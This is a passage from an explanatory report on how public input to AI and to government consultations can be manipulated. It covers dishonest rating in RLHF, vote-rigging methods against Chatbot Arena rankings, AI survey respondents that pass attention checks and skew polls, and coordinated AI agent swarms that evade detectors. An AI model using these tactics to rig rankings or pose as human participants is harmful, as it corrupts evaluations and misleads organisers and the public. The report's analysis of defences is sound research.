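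Testing only the finalists can't show whether the model wrongly rejected a popular draft, because the finalists are the drafts it rated highly. The organiser could add one or two randomly chosen drafts to the ballot, which would mean a little more reading. If a random draft often beat the finalists, the predictions would be of little use.

The comparison is much less useful for catching individual liars. A careful liar tells the same story in the text and in the ranking, so the ranking matches the prediction. A mismatch may come from a participant whom the model misread, or from one who changed their mind after reading the drafts, which is the purpose of deliberation. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. An organiser who excluded participants with poor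 matches would exclude these people first.

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would help people whose preferences the model predicts wrongly and make the process less opaque. Revel and Pénigaud describe the predicted preferences as uninterpretable, which means that participants otherwise can't tell how their words became votes. But showing the rankings would also help liars, who could see at once whether a false opinion had worked and could replace the prediction with any ranking they liked. This would remove the protection that came from having to write prose. This risk may be acceptable in a small group where the stakes are low.

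### Limiting who can propose statements

An organiser can block statements written to score well with the predictor by letting only its own model write candidates. This gives the organiser more control over the agenda, because it chooses that model and its instructions. Blair and Larson object that systems like the Habermas Machine apply fairness only in the vote on finished drafts. A voting rule can't select a statement that a minority would have wanted if the drafting model never writes it.

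Closing the list of candidates may also make the result less representative. In *Habermolt*'s comparison, one method had a single model write 15 candidates for the agents to rank. The winning candidates beat the standard single-model statement in only 24% of clear verdicts with one judge and 36% with the other, far below the rates for the platform's open method. The judges were again language models, and the agents apparently behaved normally.

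As a compromise, the organiser could let participants propose statements but require several others to support each one before it enters the vote. That would stop a lone attacker from entering hundreds of versions, unless they had enough sockpuppets. The organiser could also close proposals before the ranking starts and have everyone rank the complete list, which would remove the advantage that late additions have on *Habermolt*.

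Nobody has measured how much any of these defences helps, but the experiment would be fairly simple. Tessler and colleagues paid human mediators a bonus for every statement that their group preferred. Researchers could similarly pay one participant in each group to move the result towards a secret target, and compare those groups with groups where nobody had a target. Repeating the experiment without the human vote would show how much of the protection comes from people and how much from the model. Researchers would have to study the 2,110 people whose answers trained the model separately, because dishonest rankings at that stage could bias the predictions for every later group.

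## Can people who rate AI answers gain by rating dishonestly?

Raters can gain by lying when the training method takes account of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In theory, they can't gain when the method counts only which answer each person prefers and the AI then gives each answer as often as people chose it. Public rating exercises fall somewhere between these two cases.

### From ratings to behaviour

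Developers call the process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model so that its scores for the answers match these choices as closely as possible. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Finally, the AI writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters therefore also influence answers they never saw. If they consistently favour answers that recommend seeing a doctor, the AI may give this advice about symptoms that none of the rated answers covered.

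The formula measures how strongly people prefer an answer by how consistently they choose it. A gap of 0.4 between two answers' scores means that people choose the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Someone who mildly prefers cautious answers can therefore appear to prefer them strongly by choosing the cautious one every time.

### The average and the median

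Suppose three people say how cautious an AI should be, with higher numbers meaning more caution. They want levels of 2, 4 and 9, and the organiser uses the average, 5. If the third person reports 21 instead of 9, the average becomes (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9, the level they want. The first person could respond by reporting −19, which would bring the average down to 2. If the numbers have no limit, each can keep answering the other with a more extreme one.

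A scale from 0 to 10 would reduce the damage, because the third person could report at most 10, moving the average to 5.3. They would still gain a little, and someone whose ideal was 6 would have more room to exaggerate upwards than the third person does.

If the organiser uses the median instead, the result is 4, even if the third person reports 21. The third person can change the median only by reporting a number below 4, which moves it further from 9. The first person can only raise it, which moves it away from their ideal, and the second person's ideal is already the result. Nobody gains by lying, as long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal.

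The median achieves this by ignoring how far apart the reports are, so it would still be 4 if the third person's ideal were 900. It works only if each report comes from a different person. If the third person adds two sockpuppets that also report 9, the reports are 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9. The median then rises from 4 to 9, while the average rises only from 5 to 6.6.

### What one dishonest rater can do

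AI answers differ in many ways at once, which lets raters lie more subtly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask when such training is strategyproof, which they define as honesty being each rater's best choice on average, whatever the other raters report. They assume that each rater values an answer by adding up its features, weighted by how much that rater cares about each one.

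One of their proofs uses two abstract features, which could stand for directness and warmth. Answer A has half a point of each, and answer B has three-quarters of a point of directness and no warmth. One rater values only directness, and the other only warmth. A is worth 1/2 to each rater, for a total of 1, while B is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second, for a total of 3/4. A method that maximises the total therefore picks A.

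Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness. A seems to be worth nothing to them, so its total drops to 1/2 and the method picks B. The first rater gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. With a slightly different second rater, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can eliminate almost all the benefit the group would have received. In this example, everyone else wants one feature, and the liar claims to want another that nobody values, including the liar. The lie works because the others care only weakly, while the liar claims the strongest preference the method allows. A developer could block it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size before adding them, although the lie about warmth would survive some versions of this.

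Making a method fully strategyproof can make its results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or 0.1 per cent with 1,000 raters.

The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which largely limits such methods to following one fixed rater or choosing between two fixed options. If a method always follows the same rater, and that rater slightly prefers an answer everyone else hates to one everyone else loves, the method picks the hated answer. Because this disagreement is extreme, the 1/k figure is a poor guide to what happens in a typical group.

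### A median for each feature

To avoid this trade-off, Kleine Buening and colleagues make additional assumptions about the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights from that person's comparisons and takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it calculates a range of plausible weights for each rater. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

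The method handles one feature at a time, so it works only if the AI can change each feature without affecting the others. That was impossible with answers A and B, where more directness meant less warmth. Real answers often have such trade-offs too. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. The developer also has to know which features matter, and people's satisfaction has to be a weighted sum of them.

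If all this holds, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The full bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover the AI's possible behaviours. OpenAI's collective alignment exercise yielded at most 120 comparisons per participant (six pairs from each of 20 rankings). With ten features, √(d/n) would be about 0.29, and halving it would take four times as many comparisons.

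Raters still have some incentive to exaggerate because the method might estimate a mild preference as its opposite. A rater can prevent this by overstating the preference. In the researchers' analysis, such exaggeration doesn't harm the group, since it only makes the estimate more likely to match the direction of the rater's true preference.

The guarantee for the group as a whole is much weaker. The shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to

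√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again leaving out coverage and logarithmic terms. More raters shrink the first term but increase the second. With 1,000 raters and ten features, the second term falls below 1 only when each person makes ten million comparisons. The method may perform far better than this, but the formula gives the organiser of an ordinary public exercise no assurance that it will.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more raters join. The argument for this seems to hold only if opinions are spread evenly around the average. If a third of people want 2, a third want 4 and a third want 9, the median stays at 4 and the average at 5 however many raters join. More seriously, if 60% of people slightly dislike a feature and 40% badly need it, the median reflects the view of the 60%. Blind users who need detailed image descriptions could lose out this way.

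Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than experiments on human raters, so it is unknown how well it would work where the assumptions hold only approximately, or whether people would understand it well enough to see that lying wouldn't benefit them.

### When only the direction of a preference counts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. They also assume that people value answers as weighted sums of features. They show that the trained AI then has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that, for every question, draws one rater at random and follows that rater's choice between the two answers. If six out of ten raters choose A on every question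 of a certain kind, the AI behaves as though it favoured A 60% of the time.

In what Wojtowicz and colleagues call the deterministic limit, raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. A rater who lies about a question then only gives their share of the lottery to the answer they like less. They can't shift that share to a question they care about more, or signal that they feel strongly. Telling the truth is therefore best on every question, so RLHF becomes a strategyproof voting rule.

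The incentive to rate dishonestly returns when honest raters don't always choose the same answer. In a group of ten, a rater who would honestly choose A 60% of the time adds 6 percentage points to A's share, but can add 10 by choosing A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating a preference always helps the rater in this setting, and that overstating it more helps more. But the difference from the voting rule shrinks quickly as raters become more consistent. The bound on that difference is about 13 times smaller if raters choose their preferred answer at least 95% of the time on every question than if they do so at least 60% of the time.

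The lottery rule ignores how much people care, so in the worst case it can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four because the most damaging kind of disagreement did not arise. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have been better off with an AI that chose at random. The raters had made these choices for other studies, so the tests don't measure whether anyone would lie under the lottery rule.

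### Which assumption fits a public exercise?

The two theories are compatible because they let raters lie about different things. Kleine Buening's raters can misreport both what they prefer and how strongly they prefer it, while raters in the deterministic limit can misreport only which answer they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues give this explanation, and their result for wavering raters agrees with the earlier finding that RLHF can be manipulated.

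The theories also differ in what the AI does with the ratings. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise look for the single best behaviour according to the reported preferences, while in the lottery result the AI favours answers in proportion to the votes. If a developer trains the AI to always give the top-scoring answer, a rater can gain by lying only about which of two answers is better. Suppose answers A and B are close rivals and C is far behind. A supporter of A who falsely chooses C over B lowers B's score and may put A in front. In the lottery, this lie would only make the AI favour C over B more often, which the rater doesn't want.

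A single choice between two answers fits the deterministic assumption fairly well. A rater can't partly choose an answer, and someone who always chooses the answer they slightly prefer isn't lying in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's participants ranked answers, which also shows only which ones they preferred, not by how much. But they also rated written criteria from −10 to 10, and they could exaggerate those ratings in the same way as the numbers 2, 4 and 9.

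Other conditions are less likely to hold. The lottery result requires the rated questions to match those the AI will face in use, but an organiser may deliberately choose controversial ones. It also requires the AI to reproduce the vote shares exactly, whereas RLHF usually pushes it towards high scores. Asking raters which answer they prefer, instead of how strongly they prefer it, should therefore reduce the reward for exaggerating, but it doesn't make a real exercise strategyproof. It also gives a person who finds an answer dangerous the same weight as one who dislikes its tone.

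### Rigging a leaderboard

Public rankings of AI models use the same Bradley–Terry formula, and researchers have measured how much targeted votes can change the rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by scores calculated from these votes.

Hiding the models' names from voters offers little protection, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They gathered answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote only when the target appeared.

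In an offline simulation with past votes, 696 dishonest votes lifted the second-placed model to first. The attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the target model rarely came up. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The ranking formula calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank. In a simulation that started from about 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who rigged every vote, instead of waiting for the target model to appear, could raise its rank with only hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, adding about 27,000 ordinary votes moved a small model up one place, while rigged votes moved it up 15.

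*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakness by showing that Bradley–Terry rankings behave like the Borda count, which is known to be open to strategic voting. To promote a target model, an attacker votes for it when it appears and for the worse model when it doesn't, which is the same lie as choosing C over B. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, moving a model up two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. With about 10%, this rule moved models up by as many as 15 places. The attacker could also add copies of models that the target usually beats, or choose prompts that suit the target. Combining the methods raised one model by 45 places.

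All three studies were simulations. Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. A change in ranking also doesn't prove that dishonest ratings would change an AI's answers if it were trained on them.

A public exercise would be easier to manipulate in one respect, because raters can see from the text which answer supports their side and don't need to identify a model. But if the organiser chooses the prompts and answers, as OpenAI did, participants can't use attacks that depend on adding their own.

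Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. After learning of the attack, its developers began adding a CAPTCHA test and logins. These measures make it harder to cast thousands of votes, but they don't stop a real person from casting a few dishonest ones. Those few can matter in a small exercise. If 1,000 people each rate 5 to 20 of 1,000 prompts, the average prompt has 5 to 20 raters, so each rater casts 5% to 20% of the votes on it.

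### What an organiser would have to measure

A dishonest choice looks the same as an honest one, so an organiser needs something to compare it with and has to build that comparison into the exercise from the start. No developer appears to have published a test based on such a comparison, but a few measurements would help.

The organiser could tell a random half of the raters that their choices will train a public model, and the other half that their choices are only for research. Both statements would have to be true, so the second group's ratings could not go into training. If the groups chose differently, the stakes must have changed how people rated. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in support for an answer from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 people per group if each rates it once. A difference would not prove dishonesty, because people may also think harder when their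 choices matter.

The organiser could also compare each person's ratings with a choice that affects only that person, such as which of two assistants to use for a week after the exercise. Someone who rated cautious answers highly but picked the less cautious assistant may have rated strategically, or may sincerely want stricter rules for other people, for example because children will use the public model.

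The organiser could show some pairs of answers twice, in reverse order the second time, to measure how often raters change their choice. This would show how close the group is to the deterministic limit, where raters' choices are fully consistent and exaggerating no longer benefits them. It would be a poor way to identify individuals who exaggerate, since a rater who never changes their choice may just be careful.

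None of these tests would reliably reveal one strategic rater among a thousand. To find one, the organiser would have to refit the reward model without each rater in turn and check how much the AI's likely answers change. This requires labelling every rating with a stable rater ID, which the pooled data of ordinary RLHF lack. An honest rater may also have unusual influence, for example because they are the only person in the sample who speaks a particular language, so the organiser should examine the answers that changed before removing anybody's ratings.

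## How can organisers check who is taking part without excluding people?

Organisers can't fully check who is taking part without excluding some people. To stop one person from posing as many, they have to ask for something that is hard to have twice, such as an identity document, a phone or a place on a list. Some honest people don't have it or would rather not show it. Lighter checks turn away fewer people but stop less abuse. Jensen describes a direct trade-off between access and assurance in *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk about research at the University of Oklahoma.

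Leaving spam in place can also drive people away. Jensen's team built a copy of regulations.gov and asked people to comment on an invented gun rule, showing some of them a docket that already contained duplicate spam comments. People who were engaged with the issue commented anyway and became more confrontational, but the spam discouraged the much larger group who were merely aware of the issue. Jensen doesn't report how many gave up.

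The main options differ in whom they stop and whom they exclude:

| Check | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it may shut out | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Simple scripts | Paid people and some AI agents | Some disabled people | Little, apart from browser data |
| Confirmed email | Use of a real address without its owner's knowledge | New addresses that the attacker opens | People without email, or who miss the message | An address, often with a name in it |
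| Traffic monitoring | Bursts from a few sources | Slow campaigns over many connections | People who share a connection, as in a library | Internet address, device and time |
| Government identity | Invented people and most duplicates | Lent, sold or hijacked accounts | People without documents, or afraid to show them | Legal identity |
| Anonymous credential | Second accounts | Lent or sold credentials | People the issuer doesn't enrol | Only that the holder is eligible, if it works as intended |
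| Invitation list | Outsiders | Forwarded invitations and a biased list | Everyone not on the list | Usually contact details |
| Random panel | Campaigns that rely on turnout | Differences in who accepts | Nearly everyone | Contact details, often age and income too |

### Light checks

A CAPTCHA is a test that most people can pass and simple software can't. It doesn't establish who anyone is, so somebody who files 300 comments by hand can pass it every time.

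Email confirmation does more to prevent impersonation. The organiser sends a link to the address on each comment and counts the comment only if somebody clicks it. In Forsyth County, commissioners found out that residents hadn't sent the pipeline emails only because the commissioners happened to reply. Confirmation links would have let them check with every supposed sender beforehand. But an attacker can open new addresses for almost nothing and confirm them all, so this check is better at stopping the misuse of real people's names than at stopping inflated comment counts.

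Jensen also recommends watching network traffic for spurts of submissions. A genuine campaign can also cause a spurt, so it is worth a closer look but is a poor reason to delete submissions.

The urban planners Planning Magazine interviewed prefer questions that ask for little personal information. Nader Afzalan suggests asking for a ZIP code, or asking people who comment on a bike lane whether they cycle regularly. Kelly Hickler also favours ZIP codes, because people who fear a data leak may stay away if asked for more. However, ZIP codes are more useful for sorting comments by area than for catching fake ones, since anyone can look one up and an attacker with a purchased contact list already has the right ones.

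The South Coast air district is considering human verification for all submissions. That could stop a script, but it wouldn't show that the person who passed the test is the one named on the comment.

### AI survey respondents

Organisers can avoid an open portal by paying a survey company for participants, as Anthropic did for its constitution exercise, but this now offers less protection than it once did. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that he had built an AI respondent that kept to an assigned background, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to its supposed education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It could also follow an instruction to push a poll in a chosen direction.

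Attention checks therefore can't show that a respondent is human. Anthropic's two screening questions about familiarity with AI presumably wouldn't have stopped an AI agent either. But Westwood's test didn't measure how many respondents in commercial panels are software, and a survey company's sign-up checks might still keep some agents out. Someone who runs agents to collect survey payments also has no reason to favour one side, so their agents would mostly add the model's typical opinions to the data.

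Detecting machine-written text is no longer a dependable alternative. Jensen's team developed a way to detect duplicate comments with over 90% accuracy, compared with 85–87% for existing methods. Generative AI then made it possible to produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes. Jensen now calls detection extremely challenging and warns that it may wrongly filter out legitimate comments.

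### Swarms of AI agents

Anyone who can run one convincing AI respondent can try to run thousands. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, use "swarm" to mean AI agents with separate personas that coordinate, adapt to whatever works and stay active for long periods. Older bots could be detected because they acted alike. Agents in a swarm can write in different styles and post at different times, which removes the similarity that most detectors of coordinated accounts rely on.

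The paper is a warning from more than 20 researchers about a threat they consider imminent, and it does not document any detected swarms. It also acknowledges that earlier campaigns achieved little. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. This is less reassuring for consultation organisers, because a swarm can influence a consultation by having its agents counted as participants, without changing people's minds as it would have to on social media.

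Schroeder and colleagues aim most of their proposals at social platforms, AI developers and governments. They want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behaviour, with independent audits and public dashboards to prevent misuse of the monitoring. This would be harder for a six-week consultation than for a platform, because the consultation has no earlier behaviour to compare new accounts with.

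Their proposal to run simulations is easier to adopt. Defenders would release hostile AI agents into a copy of the system, see which ones the detectors miss, and adjust the detectors. An organiser could do this before opening a consultation, without putting real participants at risk. But it would prepare the organiser only for attacks that somebody had thought to simulate.

The paper also proposes an AI Influence Observatory with United Nations backing. It would combine anonymised signals from platforms and AI developers with reports from civil society, and publish a searchable database of verified incidents. A regional air district that receives a suspicious burst of emails could then learn whether investigators had seen the same pattern elsewhere. This would work only if companies shared their data and the observatory covered small consultations as well as elections.

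Other proposals would help organisers less. Browser tools that label suspicious posts might help readers of a public docket, but neither these tools nor pre-release tests of how persuasive AI models are would affect the count. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of where content and accounts come from, but they warn that proof of being human is not a complete solution. Millions of people lack formal identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues would prioritise regulating the companies that sell large-scale manipulation.

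### Proving uniqueness without a name

Some credentials can show that each participant is a separate, eligible person without revealing who they are. *TrustRate* (Dwivedula, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for anonymous reviews that can combine two cryptographic tools. A blind signature works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An identity provider checks that someone is eligible and signs a token without seeing it, so the provider can't recognise the token when its owner uses it later. A unique ring signature proves that a vote came from somebody in an eligible group without revealing who, and it also shows if the same person votes twice.

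The size of the group limits the protection. If an attacker controls some of the voters, their chance of guessing who cast a particular honest vote is, for practical purposes, at most

1 / (all voters − voters the attacker controls)

If an attacker controls 50 of 200 voters, the chance of identification is at most 1 in 150. This limit doesn't account for what people write, so a comment that mentions its author's street and job may still identify them.

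Enrolment is the weak point because somebody has to decide who gets a credential. TrustRate can tie membership to a unique smartphone, which presumably lets a person with three phones join three times and excludes anyone without one. It can instead rely on an outside identity provider, but people without the right documents may be unable to join, and a dishonest provider could enrol people who don't exist. Once enrolled, a person can sell their credential or let an AI agent use it, and the system will still count one legitimate participant.

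Dwivedula and colleagues ran a prototype on 2,200 virtual machines, which tested whether the software could handle the load but not whether residents would understand or trust it. An ordinary government login would be more familiar and would prevent duplicates about as well, but the organiser or the login service might learn who said what.

### Choosing participants at random

No identity check can stop a campaign whose members are all real people. In a region with 10 million adults, a campaign might enlist 20,000 of them, or 0.2%. If they and 5,000 other people each made one submission through an open portal, the campaign would supply 80% of the submissions. A random panel of 1,000 adults would include about two campaign members on average, and the chance of including more than five is under 2%.

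Dwivedula and colleagues trace the difference to the way people spend their time. Most honest reviewers rate only a few things, and they spread out over many topics. Hijackers have far more time for reviewing, and can all choose the same target. On an open portal, the number of accounts they need in order to supply a share ρ of the submissions is

honest submissions × ρ / (1 − ρ)

A group that wants to supply half the input needs as many accounts as there are honest participants, which is 5,000 in this example. To expect half the seats on a random panel, it would need half the adult population, or 5 million people, because it can't choose where its members end up. TrustRate applies this idea by letting a random group of, say, 200 users review each item.

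The figure of two members assumes that everyone invited accepts. If all the campaign's members accept but only 5% of other people do, the organiser has to invite about 19,300 people to fill the panel, and about 39 of the 1,000 panellists will come from the campaign. That is nearly twenty times the campaign's share of the population, though still under 4% of the panel. Balancing the panel by age and income wouldn't correct this, since the campaign's members may vary in both.

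A random draw also needs a list of people to draw from. If the organiser draws from registered accounts, sockpuppets get seats in proportion to their number. An electoral roll has few sockpuppets but omits people who can't vote, and an address list omits people with no fixed home. Many online surveys draw their samples from company panels, which include only people who volunteered to join.

The low odds of selection that keep the campaign out also work against small minorities. A group of 10,000 people with a rare disability would have one member on the panel on average, and a 37% chance of having none. The organiser can invite such a group separately, but then has to decide which groups qualify. Organisers also can't protect panel members from what they read beforehand, so a swarm could still try to influence them through social media.

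### Asking senders whether they wrote the comment

After a consultation, an organiser can check for forged comments by contacting a random sample of the named senders. If a share p of the comments is forged, the chance that a sample of n contains no forgery is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% are forged and the organiser contacts 60 senders, this chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The check then finds at least one forgery more than 95% of the time, provided everyone replies truthfully.

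Even if all 60 people confirm their comments, many others in the batch could still be forged. The organiser could then be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the batch is forged, but 5% of a batch the size of South Coast's would be 1,000 comments.

Non-response weakens the check in two ways. The simpler is that it shrinks the sample. If only 20 of the 60 reply, and forged and genuine comments are equally likely to get a reply, the chance of missing every forgery rises from 4.6% to 36%. In the South Coast district, five of 172 people replied. At that rate, an organiser would have to contact about 2,060 people to hear from 60.

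The other problem is that victims of forgery may be more or less likely to reply than genuine senders, and a larger sample doesn't fix this:

- If the forger invented most of the addresses, few messages reach anybody who could object. Suppose half of the genuine senders reply, but only 10% of the messages about forged comments get an answer. The check then misses every forgery 74% of the time.
- If victims are angry and genuine senders have lost interest, the result is skewed the other way. With reply rates of 30% for victims and 3% for genuine senders, forgeries make up 5% of the comments but about 34% of the replies.

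Even if all five South Coast replies were truthful, the share of forgeries among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Organisers would learn more by telephoning and writing to the same 60 people until most of them answer than by emailing 2,000 people once. They should also get contact details from a source other than the comment, because a forger who controls the address given there can reply "yes".

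This check is hard to combine with anonymity, since the organiser can't phone a person whose name it doesn't have. It can also frighten genuine critics, who may wonder why a public agency wants to know whether they complained. A short message that quotes the comment and asks only whether they sent it would be less alarming than a call from an investigator.

### Advice, laws and investigations in the United States

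The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) makes non-binding recommendations to federal agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) covers three kinds of comment that pose different problems. Mass comments arrive in large volumes from the public, often with the same wording. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who didn't submit them.

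For mass comments, ACUS recommends software that groups duplicates. It suggests that campaign organisers could file one comment with many signatures, and that agencies could display one example of identical comments, as long as the reported total includes every copy. Where they can, agencies should flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and they should consider a CAPTCHA if they run their own comment sites. People should be able to report comments falsely sent in their names, even after the deadline, and have them removed or made anonymous. An agency may still rely on the content of a forged comment if it says so and publishes a version without the name.

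Most of this holds up, but ACUS adopted it in June 2021, before today's language models made machine-written comments much harder to flag. The procedure for reporting false attribution helps only people who discover a comment falsely filed in their name, and few people search federal dockets for their own names. Filing one comment with many signatures saves work, but the agency has to check the signatures, as presentofcoding's test filing on behalf of 999,999 entities showed.

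ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it began looking for consultants for a project on processing public comments, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked people who have commented on federal rules about their experience, with replies due by 28 December. The request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI, as National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026) points out. The study may lead to a new list of best practices. A technical fix to regulations.gov alone wouldn't cover every agency. Marcum and Paine report that 129 agencies don't use it. The FCC, which received the fake net neutrality comments in 2017, has its own system.

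The General Services Administration, which runs regulations.gov, has switched off a tool that let groups collect comments on their own websites and submit them for their supporters, according to Harvard EELP's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). People can still comment on regulations.gov directly. The change makes it harder for an intermediary to submit comments in people's names without their knowledge. But it also adds a step for real supporters and removes a channel that ACUS had described as helping agencies manage large volumes of comments from identifiable organisations.

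A spokesperson for California's South Coast district said that no clear rule excluded automatically generated comments, according to ZDNet Korea. In February 2026, state Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 to let public agencies ignore feedback from AI. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists the governor's approval on 30 September.

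The bill mainly excludes AI systems, automated agents and robots from the definition of a "person" who takes part in public business. A California Assembly analysis lists many local governments as supporters. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The analysis also describes proposed amendments to preserve people's own use of AI.

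The opponents are right that a definition has limits. An agency still has to work out which comments came from software, and the definition doesn't establish whether a real person agreed to a comment in their name. Whether the law creates barriers depends on how agencies use it. If they reject comments that merely sound like AI, they will lose some from people who used it to translate or edit their own words.

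Investigators could find out things that organisers can't. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) calls on California's attorney general and local prosecutors to establish where the campaigns got people's names, who paid, and whether anyone committed fraud or identity theft. The New York Attorney General's investigation of the 2017 comments traced millions of them to the companies and individuals responsible. The calls for investigation in the 2025 and 2026 cases don't appear to have led to any charges so far.

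### Who should be able to speak?

The strongest reason to allow anonymity is that some people risk more than others by speaking. One of the largest federal dockets of 2026 concerned a Census Bureau proposal that would, among other things, exclude undocumented immigrants from the population figures used to divide seats in Congress. Undocumented immigrants know directly what is at stake, but they have good reason not to show identification to the government. Afzalan suggests that the organiser validate people first and then let them speak anonymously. That protects them from their neighbours and employers, but not from the organiser or anyone who obtains its records.

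Supporters of verification can point to vulnerable people too. Someone whose name appears on a forged comment has lost control of their political voice, and may have to explain to friends or officials a view they don't hold. ACUS adds that a false name can make a comment less informative, especially if the supposed author claims to know the situation first-hand. For example, a comment about living beside a refinery is less informative if its author doesn't live there.

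Cabaldon argues that public engagement needs some friction, because effort shows officials that an opinion matters to the person who holds it, and AI can reduce that effort to zero. But friction has always affected some people more than others. Hickler points out that online comments opened consultations to people with caring responsibilities, disabilities or shift work. If participation became harder again, who took part would depend partly on who had free time.

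Campaign groups worry that measures against fake comments will also be used against mass comments. When ACUS was drafting its advice, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objected to treating comments from the public like fraudulent ones, and stressed how much communities of colour depend on being able to take part. It welcomed the draft's attempt to distinguish real comments from fake ones, but expressed concern that the draft still portrayed mass comments as a disruption. In the final version, ACUS states that widespread participation isn't a problem in itself.

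Chris Schmitz told Stokel-Walker that his remedy for flooding is to "just get every citizen to say one thing". This treats a tired parent and a professional lobbyist equally, but it would do nothing about 20,000 real people who each say the same thing. It also requires a check that nobody takes part twice, so it has the problems of whichever check the organiser chooses. Taken literally, it would exclude residents who aren't citizens and stop an engineer from reporting two separate faults in a plan. An organiser could keep most of the benefit by giving each resident one submission that they can edit and extend until the deadline.

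Random panels solve the problem of turnout by giving up universal access. Everyone on the list has the same chance of an invitation, but someone who cares deeply about the decision will almost certainly not get one. This is a serious loss if the process is meant to let people object to decisions that affect them. It matters less if the organiser only wants to know what the population thinks, which an open portal can't show even when every comment is genuine.

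The right check therefore depends on what the organiser wants from each submission. An argument, or evidence that others can verify, is equally useful whoever sends it, so an open portal with light checks is enough. A claim of personal experience may need a private check before the organiser relies on it. To estimate what percentage of people hold a view, the organiser needs a random panel. It can give the panel's members a list of the arguments from the portal, with each argument included once. The organiser would have to tell portal users from the start that it won't count how many of them agree, or they may reasonably feel misled.
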